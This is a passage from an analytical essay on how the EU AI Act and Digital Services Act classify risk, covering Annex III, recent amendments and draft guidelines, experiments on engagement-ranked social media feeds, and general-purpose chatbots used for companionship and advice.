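But the EDPS also explained that data protection law might not be enough, because it mainly protects individuals and some harms fall on groups. If predictive software gradually turns a neighbourhood into a heavily policed area, no specific resident may be able to show discrimination. The EDPS therefore wanted any AI law to protect communities and society as well as individuals. A political advertising system could cause the same difficulty, since a voter who sees a misleading message has little to complain about personally, even if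 a million others see it.

### From risky sectors to listed uses

The Commission abandoned the general test of sector and use in 2021. Its proposal for the AI Act divided systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A system could be high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use was listed in Annex III. The final Act kept both routes.

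Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses, and the examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting CVs and assessing whether someone should get a loan. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose also matches a listed use, so software that orders paper for a school is outside the list.

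The list still combines an area with a use, but legislators chose the combinations, so a provider no longer has to judge whether a sector and a use are both risky. It looks for its product's purpose among the entries, and one match is enough. The list is therefore disjunctive across its entries, although its coverage depends on which entries it includes.

Some of the areas also cut across industries. Employment is one, so software that ranks job applicants is on the list whether the employer is a hospital or a toy shop. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, which the White Paper treated as exceptions, became ordinary entries.

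This change only partly resolved the EESC's example, because Annex III divides advertising by purpose. It covers systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, and systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, except tools that only help with campaign logistics. It also covers the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not personalised prices in general or targeted advertising for shoes or loot boxes. The same advertising engine could therefore be high-risk when a provider offers it for recruitment but not when the provider offers it for games, even if the games use reaches far more people.

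The Act also addresses part of the "all or nothing" objection. It bans some practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and sets transparency duties for some systems that are not high-risk. Those rules can apply to entertainment software. For minimal-risk systems, though, the Act has little resembling the general safeguards that the EDPS wanted. The nearest equivalent is a duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, which applies to providers and to organisations that use AI. In 2026 the legislators softened this duty from ensuring a sufficient level of knowledge to taking measures that support it.

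The European Parliament and Council also added a ban that applies regardless of sector. It covers systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not market such a system if producing this material is its intended purpose, *or* if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without major technical changes *and* lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if it is labelled as entertainment and its instructions omit the forbidden purpose. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Parliament and the Council explained that they added it because such systems had come into widespread use since they adopted the Act, so the ban came after the harm had appeared.

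### Where the AI Act still requires every condition

#### Systems in regulated products

The product route in Article 6(1) is conjunctive because an AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out this route separately from Annex III, and a system needs to qualify through only one of them to be classified as high-risk.

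Annex I includes laws on medical devices, lifts and toys, so a product made for amusement can qualify. A feed or playlist generator that people use on a website is not one of these products, so it does not meet the first condition. The AI inside a toy does not meet the second condition if the toy does not need a third-party assessment.

The 2026 amendments clarified both conditions, mostly by narrowing them. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar purposes is no longer a safety component if it has nothing to do with safety. A third-party assessment also no longer counts if the product needs it only for reasons that do not affect health or safety, such as radio interference.

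The legislators limited the first of these exclusions. A system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its provider calls it. For example, software that predicts where a lift should wait is a convenience, but if a fault in it could open the doors between floors, it is a safety component. A provider therefore cannot escape the rule merely by rewriting the system's intended purpose. The limit does less to address harms from software that works as its designers intended, such as a game that keeps children awake because it is very good at holding their attention.

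#### Exemptions from the list

Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system in Annex III out of the high-risk category if it meets one of four conditions. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, improve the result of a finished human activity, or detect patterns in past decisions, provided it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Software that polishes the language of a report someone has already written meets the third condition. The exemption rests on the idea that such systems pose no significant risk to health, safety or rights. It excludes low-risk systems from the listed uses, roughly as the White Paper's appointment example excluded a low-risk use from a risky sector.

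Because profiling rules out the exemption, the high-risk category under Annex III is:

*listed use AND (profiles people OR meets none of the four conditions)*

Under this formula, profiling people keeps a listed system in the high-risk category but cannot put an unlisted one there. A low-stakes product such as a music service may build a detailed profile of every listener, but if its use is not on the list, the profiling does not affect its classification.

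The 2026 amendments reduced the information a provider must register when it claims the exemption, but national authorities can still ask to see its documented assessment.

#### Adding a new use

The sector condition persists most clearly in Article 7(1), which lets the Commission add a use to Annex III only if it falls within a listed area *and* is risky enough. When the Commission compares risks, it also considers whether the use has already caused harm, but it makes that comparison only for uses in one of the eight areas.

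So even if researchers found that an entertainment app had caused 50,000 serious injuries, the Commission could not add such apps to the list on its own authority, though it could consider adding a less harmful educational app. The EESC's objection therefore also applies to the power to amend the law.

Removing a use from the list also requires two conditions, that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that its removal does not reduce the overall level of protection. Requiring both is more cautious here than requiring either one, as it is for exemptions.

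Only the Parliament and the Council can add a new area, by amending the Act. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of uses every year. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate whether Annex III needs new or wider areas, and it can then propose an amendment. This is slower than letting the Commission add any sufficiently dangerous use, but there is a constitutional reason for it, since elected legislators may not want the Commission to extend costly duties to whole new industries by itself. Even when the Commission adds a use within an existing area, the Parliament or the Council can stop the change by objecting within three months.

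Amendments can sometimes pass quickly. The Commission proposed the 2026 changes in late 2025, and they became law the following July. The legislators had reason to hurry because the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and many firms and authorities were not ready. A newly discovered harm from entertainment software might not create the same urgency.

### Guidelines and deadlines

Even a precise list of uses can leave borderline cases unclear. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk by 2 February 2026. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission missed that deadline and published a draft for consultation on 19 May. The consultation had closed by 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt.

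It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) lists the main developments up to 24 November, which include a new draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights but no final classification guidelines. The May draft is still useful evidence of how the Commission reads the Act, including for recommender systems and general-purpose chatbots. But it is not binding, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that authoritative interpretation of the Act is up to the EU's Court of Justice.

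The high-risk duties have not started. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The legislators' main reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. European Parliament Research notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems in October 2026. The first high-risk systems will therefore come under the full duties seven years and nine months after the White Paper.

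Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If even one unit is sold in time, later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the release date has in effect become another condition for the high-risk duties to apply.

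The 2026 amendments to the Act make the Commission the supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The legislators justified this by the platforms' "potential to cause complex and large societal harms". An audience of hundreds of millions therefore determines who supervises an AI system, but does not put the system on the high-risk list. The legislators made the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining these platforms' AI.

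## Social media feeds and the harm of ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks the items each user sees. Facebook, TikTok and X use one to fill the main feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the app. Most of these posts look harmless. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) found that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020, and news 6.7%. But Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States alone, so even if ranking affected each user only slightly, the total effect could be large.

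### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter, now called X, used to show people posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Since 2016 it has ranked posts by their predicted relevance to each user. Most large platforms now do something similar, and they judge relevance mainly by how likely a user is to engage with a post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

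The software typically multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

*score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 15 and a two-minute stay 10. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of replying and a 2% chance of staying, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.55. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an insult aimed at a political party, a 6% chance of replying and a 2% chance of staying, so the insult scores 0.05 + 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.15. It appears above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the company cut the weight of a reply to 1, the photo would score 0.41 and the insult 0.31.

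The ranking formula has no term for anger or politics. If insults attract replies and replies have a high weight, insults will rise in the feed whether or not anyone at the company wants them to. This matters for any law that depends on what a system is intended to do.

### What ranking amplifies

Amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives a post compared with some baseline, usually a chronological feed. When Twitter introduced ranking, it kept a random 1% of its users on chronological feeds, which provided an unusually good baseline. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues compared this group with a sample of users with ranked feeds in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). For example, if 30% of people with ranked feeds see a politician's posts, against 20% of people with chronological feeds, the amplification is 30/20 − 1 = 50%.

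"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party, in some cases by more than 200%. In six countries the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and in Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

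A politician's party did not predict how much ranking amplified that individual politician. A party's amplification can differ from its members' because their audiences can overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach 10 people on chronological feeds and 20 on ranked feeds, so each has an amplification of 100%. If the two always reach the same people, the party's amplification is also 100%. But if they reach the same 10 people on chronological feeds and two separate groups of 20 on ranked feeds, the party's reach grows from 10 people to 40, an amplification of 300%.

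Huszár and colleagues could not fully separate the two groups of users, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had found through ranking and shared. They think their figures probably understate the effect as a result. Twitter also employed or paid several of the researchers, though outsiders probably could not have run this experiment.

The meaning of an amplification figure depends heavily on its baseline. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared partisan test accounts on X with politically balanced ones during the 2024 US election. Left-leaning accounts got more posts from left-leaning users and right-leaning accounts got more from right-leaning users, with average amplification of 37% and 30% among the most recommended users. These figures measure how far X tailored feeds to each side, so they do not contradict the finding that Twitter's ranking favoured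 right-wing parties in 2020. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* also found tailoring. Among 51 far-left volunteers, ranking amplified posts from far-left friends by about 22%, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 43%.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Tweets from the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings vary) more anger than the newest tweets, and 0.24 SD more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt 0.17 SD worse about their opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed.

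Users may not want all the angry tweets that the ranking shows them. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (0.06 SD), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18 SD). So for politics at least, the ranking did not give people what they said they wanted.

Ranking by what users say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

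### From amplification to harm

A feed can become angrier without harming its users. To test for harm, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure whether the people themselves change, and the results are much weaker than those on feed content.

#### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, although on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

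Nyhan and colleagues instead reduced how many posts 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources. The share of such posts fell to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

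Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed in the chronological experiment contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% around that time, so the temporary changes may explain a good part of the difference. Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and it is less clear whether it affects the finding on attitudes.

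An average effect below 0.12 SD could also matter at Facebook's scale. Suppose hostility towards the other party follows a bell curve, and ranking raises everyone's hostility by 0.03 SD. With 231 million users, about 385,000 more people would end up at least two SD above the old average. They might not do anything harmful as a result, but an experiment that can only rule out larger effects cannot rule out a shift this small.

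#### Later experiments on X and elsewhere

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rerank X feeds without the platform's help. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. A total of 1,256 people completed the study.

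People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. But the margins of error were wide (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warmer group), and the follow-up survey came the day after the study ended. Changes in anger and sadness showed up while people were using X but not in that survey. The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect feelings, but not how much hostility X's own ranking adds, because nobody had a chronological feed for comparison.

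Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, regardless of which they had used before. People who switched from chronological to ranked became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. The views of people who switched the other way did not change.

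The likely explanation is that ranking affects whom people follow. New users of the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. This may help explain why the 2020 experiments found no effect, since they took ranking away from people who had used it for years. But only about a quarter of users had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

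We should be careful about calling this result harm. Moving to the right is no more harmful than moving to the left, and neither switch affected hostility between the parties or life satisfaction. But one company's ranking can shift opinion on a war or a criminal case without the company having to account for it, which might worry a legislator.

The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings meant to improve feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. One, for example, moved constructive posts up, and another added reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly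 worse experiences on the platforms. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a less divisive feed need not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could achieve more by changing everyone's feed.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and duration | Effect on political attitudes |
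|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 people, three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile political posts on X | 1,256 people, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
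| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off | 4,965 people, seven weeks | On: 0.12 SD more conservative. Off: no change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | 9,386 people, six months | Hostility between parties 0.03 SD lower |

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on the mechanism, in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. Overall, there is good evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people see, and some evidence that it slightly changes what each person thinks. None of these experiments shows serious injury.

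#### Rare harm and harm to children

The experiments would probably miss serious injuries if they were rare. The hypothetical billion-user feed described earlier seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. An experiment with 9,386 people would be unlikely to include even one victim, and even if it did, a survey average would not reveal the harm. The experiments by Milli, Nyhan, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues recruited only adults, so they provide little evidence about children.

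In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and awarded her damages. The verdict is compatible with an average effect close to zero, because a product can seriously harm a few people and leave most others unaffected. But the case concerned the design of the platforms more generally, including features such as endless scrolling, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. We also cannot infer from one verdict how many other children have suffered similar harm.

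American courts disagree about whether victims can sue over ranking. A 1996 law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed a claim by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking "challenge". The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court rejected a claim over Facebook's ranking by the daughter of a man murdered in a racist attack on a church in Charleston. Lawsuits therefore cannot yet reliably fill gaps in regulation, at least in the United States.

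### One feed under four versions of the EU's test

Suppose the billion-user feed has 150 million users in the EU and ranks all kinds of posts, including political ones, by engagement. Whether it would count as high-risk under EU law on AI has depended on the version of the test.

The Commission's 2020 plan would almost certainly have left it out, since social media was not among the examples of risky sectors.

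#### Parliament's amendment of June 2023

The European Parliament tried to include such feeds in the AI Act's high-risk category. It adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the recommender systems of major social media platforms among the additions. The amendments themselves, in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), also widened the Act's description of harm to include psychological and societal harm.

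"Major" platforms were those the EU had designated as very large under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In a note on the text that Parliament's committees had approved in May, the consultancy Deloitte explained that these platforms were included because they have so many users that they can strongly influence public opinion, elections and online safety. A system on the list also had to pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

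Parliament's trigger was therefore still conjunctive, because it required a social media recommender, a very large platform and a significant risk. But it made reach a condition and did not require a sensitive sector, so our feed could have met all three conditions. The third would have been the most disputed. A platform could have cited the experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published a month after the vote, as evidence that its ranking had little effect.

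The final Act omits Parliament's entry for feeds without explanation, but overlap with the DSA is the most plausible reason. Even Parliament expected that complying with the AI Act would help platforms meet their DSA duties, and it suggested giving enforcement to the DSA authorities. The final Act's preamble instead treats the DSA's risk management as the main framework for AI built into very large platforms.

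The omission may have mattered less than it seems. The high-risk duties, which cover matters like data quality and accuracy, suit a system that can make a wrong decision about someone, such as software that rejects a job applicant. They suit a feed less well, because it can predict replies very accurately from excellent data and still fill up with insults.

#### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The final Annex III does keep another of Parliament's additions, the entry on influencing elections. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, this entry covers a system only if influencing the vote is its intended purpose and people are directly exposed to its output. Our feed meets only the second condition.

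The draft says that to count as high-risk, a system must aim at electoral influence and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". General recommender systems should therefore not count as high-risk, even though the draft accepts that they "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions". A system's actual effect does not change its classification. A tool sold to win votes is high-risk even if it persuades nobody. A feed that shifts millions of opinions as a by-product of maximising replies is not high-risk, but the same ranking software would be if a provider adapted it to target political advertisements.

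| Test | What it requires | The billion-user feed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's plan, 2020 | A listed risky sector AND a risky use, or a rare exception | Almost certainly not high-risk |
| Parliament's amendment, June 2023 | Social media recommender AND very large platform AND significant risk | High-risk if the risk is significant |
| Final Annex III, 2024 | A listed use, with no entry for feeds | Not high-risk unless it is intended to influence voting |
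| Draft guidelines, May 2026 | Intended to influence voting AND people directly exposed | Expressly excluded |

The Commission has a reasonable case. The word "intended" is in the Act, and guidelines cannot remove it. Providers must also classify a system before they put it on the market, when they know its purpose but not yet its effects. And a test based on the potential to influence opinions alone could cover every news app and search engine. These points are less persuasive for feeds that have operated for a decade and whose effects researchers can measure.

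In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, proposes as a compromise a separate high-risk category for recommender systems that companies specifically tune to promote or suppress electoral content. The category would cover a platform that quietly promoted one party. It might also cover Facebook's emergency changes of 2020, which made false claims about the election less visible. Extra scrutiny of such changes could be worthwhile, but it might make a company slower to introduce them. The category would still exclude our feed, because the company has not tuned it for elections.

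### The Digital Services Act as an answer

The draft guidelines cite other EU laws on election manipulation, including the DSA and a regulation on political advertising. The DSA is the most important for feeds. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. Our feed, with 150 million, qualifies whatever its sector or intended purpose, so a company cannot avoid these duties by calling it entertainment.

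A designated platform must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and the assessment must consider its recommender systems. The risks include:

- the spread of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on public debate, elections and public security
- effects on public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being.

The platform must then reduce the risks it finds, for instance by changing how it ranks posts, and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. These duties fit the problem better than high-risk status under the AI Act would, because they address what the feed does to people and society. However, they rely heavily on the platform's own risk assessment, and a company has little incentive to find that its most profitable feature is harmful.

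A very large platform must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling users. But the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that this option may do little for existing users, who would keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed.

#### Enforcement

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The fine did not concern ranking, but the obstacles to researchers still matter for feeds. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not announce most changes to their ranking, so outsiders may not know what they are measuring.

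In a more relevant case, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach the preliminary view that the app's addictive design breaks the DSA. It cited endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The preliminary view does not establish a breach, and TikTok has a chance to respond. The case shows that the DSA can apply to the design of a feed, but two years is a long delay for children using the app.

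#### What a user count misses

The threshold of 45 million is easy to understand, but it counts each monthly user once, regardless of how long they spend on the service. A platform with 44 million users who each spend two hours a day falls below the threshold with 88 million hours of daily use, while one with 46 million users who each spend five minutes a day exceeds it with less than four million hours.

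A user count also doesn't show who the users are or where they live. An app with ten million users, all children, is far too small to qualify. A platform that every adult in Estonia uses would have about 1.1 million users, under 3% of the threshold, but it could affect an Estonian election more than a much larger platform with few users there.

The trigger is also partly conjunctive, because a service must be both large and either a search engine or an online platform. An online platform stores content that its users provide and distributes it to the public. A streaming service that recommends only films it has licensed does not do this, so it would be exempt from these duties even with 100 million users. That exclusion is easier to defend, because the service chooses its own catalogue and users cannot add abusive content to it.

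For the largest feeds, the DSA mostly fills the gap in Annex III, and the main uncertainty is enforcement. Smaller platforms have fewer duties under the DSA. They must explain the main factors in their rankings and protect children who use them, although the smallest firms are exempt from most of these rules. They do not have to assess how their feeds affect elections or mental health, or pay for a yearly audit. A feed just under the DSA's size threshold can therefore escape both the AI Act's high-risk duties and the DSA's strictest ones, even if it does more harm than a larger feed that has to comply.

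## General-purpose chatbots used for company and advice

A social media feed has a recognisable job, ranking posts, whereas a general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task and has no single field of use. A chatbot built on such a model will attempt most of what its users ask. In one day, someone may use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to tidy up a CV, ask about a rash and talk about a divorce. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

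A trigger based on sector works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot. If regulators classified ChatGPT as healthcare, medical rules would apply to requests for recipes, but if they classified it as ordinary consumer software, its medical advice would not be covered. A trigger based on intended purpose avoids this choice only if someone has stated a purpose, and it is mostly users who turn a chatbot into a confidant, without filing any document that says so.

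### Whose purpose counts

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions, marketing, statements and technical documents. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission distinguishes intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside it. A provider may therefore foresee a use that has no effect on how the Act classifies its system.

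Article 25 of the Act deals with firms that repurpose somebody else's system. A distributor, importer, deployer (an organisation that uses the system) or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it does any one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
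- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a recruitment agency sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. This use is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, so Article 25 transfers the provider's high-risk duties to the agency. Now suppose a start-up gives the same chatbot a name, a face and a flirtatious manner, and sells it as a girlfriend. The start-up has changed the chatbot's purpose just as much, but Article 25 gives it no high-risk duties because the new purpose is not on the list.

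### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, a provider could not avoid the list simply by describing its chatbot vaguely. If a provider presents a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses. It would then treat the system as high-risk, particularly where those uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

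A disclaimer against a use is not enough if the provider promotes that use elsewhere. If a company's terms of service forbid using its chatbot for hiring, but its sales page shows a manager sorting 500 CVs with it, the chatbot is high-risk under paragraph 12. To change this, the company would have to state clear limits in all its materials and give up the sales page. This makes it harder to escape the rule by rewriting the intended purpose, because the company has to give up customers as well as change some wording.

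DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes the paragraph as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The law firm notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III.

Industry groups object to this presumption. When the consultation closed in July, they warned that the draft could classify general-purpose AI as high-risk (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). BSA, a software industry group, made the fullest version of the argument in September in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It argues that no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use, so paragraph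 12 turns a test of intended purpose into "a capability test". BSA wants the Commission to delete the words about feasible and foreseeable uses and rely on Article 25, which puts the duties on whoever repurposes a system.

BSA has a point about consistency, since two paragraphs earlier the Commission places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. But BSA overstates what the paragraph requires. A provider has to describe limits clearly and avoid contradicting them, which is much easier than making every forbidden use impossible.

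Elections may be an exception, because the Commission looks at what the chatbot does in that area. A general-purpose chatbot falls outside the entry on influencing votes if it has sufficient safeguards, such as replying that it cannot give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy welcomes this but complains that the Commission has "somewhat buried" the rule, and wants it to specify which safeguards are sufficient. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe wants the Commission to specify when an organisation that changes a system's purpose takes on the provider's duties. The European Partnership for Democracy expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

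### Companionship is not a listed use

Paragraph 12 can only add uses from the Act's own list to a chatbot's purpose. In the part of the draft on Annex III, the European Commission states that language-based AI social companions are "not specifically classified as high-risk". The exception is a companion intended to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a user's voice or face on a video call. (The draft cites the entry on biometric categorisation here, although emotion recognition has its own entry.)

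A companion designed to detect sadness in a trembling voice is high-risk, but one that detects it in the typed words "I can't stop crying" is not. The Commission also considers a system high-risk if it reads players' faces to help a studio improve a game. An entertainment product can therefore be high-risk, but only because it uses biometric data, which has little to do with whether a lonely person comes to depend on it.

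| What the chatbot is for | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Judging the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service | Yes |
| Persuading people to vote for a candidate | Yes |
| Inferring a user's emotions from their voice | Yes |
| Keeping a lonely person company by text | No |

In the mental health example, the risk classification depends heavily on the chatbot's stated purpose. An emergency service's chatbot is high-risk partly because it could misjudge how urgently someone needs help. Far more people who are suicidal may talk to a general-purpose chatbot, but triage for an emergency service is not its stated purpose.

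Paragraph 12 could still protect these people indirectly. If a provider failed to exclude recruitment as a use, its whole chatbot would be high-risk, and it would have to assess and reduce risks to health, which might include emotional dependence. But a provider that consistently excluded hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses could go on offering its chatbot for companionship without those duties.

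An AI companion inside a physical product might also qualify as high-risk through the Act's separate route for regulated products. The European Commission includes psychological trauma in its description of harm to health and does not exclude consumer goods. The AI in a talking doll could therefore be high-risk if it counts as a safety component and the doll needs a third-party assessment. This route usually doesn't cover a companion app on a phone, because the app isn't part of a regulated product.

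Other parts of the Act apply even to systems whose use is not listed. The ban on harmful manipulation can cover a companion app, and the developers of the largest models have duties that depend mainly on computing power. The Digital Services Act is less certain to cover chatbots than feeds. A chatbot does not fit its definition of an online platform well, because a private conversation is not distributed to the public, though a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine.

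### How many people are in distress

Any case for regulating these uses must start with how common they are among vulnerable people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of weekly users who showed signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so even tiny shares amount to large numbers of people.

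| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so we can't add them up. We also can't multiply them by 52 to get a yearly total, since many of the same people may return each week.

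OpenAI also warns that its detection method produces false positives, which matter a lot when a condition is rare. Suppose 800,000 users a week discuss suicidal plans, and the method finds 90% of them, or 720,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 480,000 people. The total would match the reported 1.2 million, but 40% of the people flagged would be false positives.

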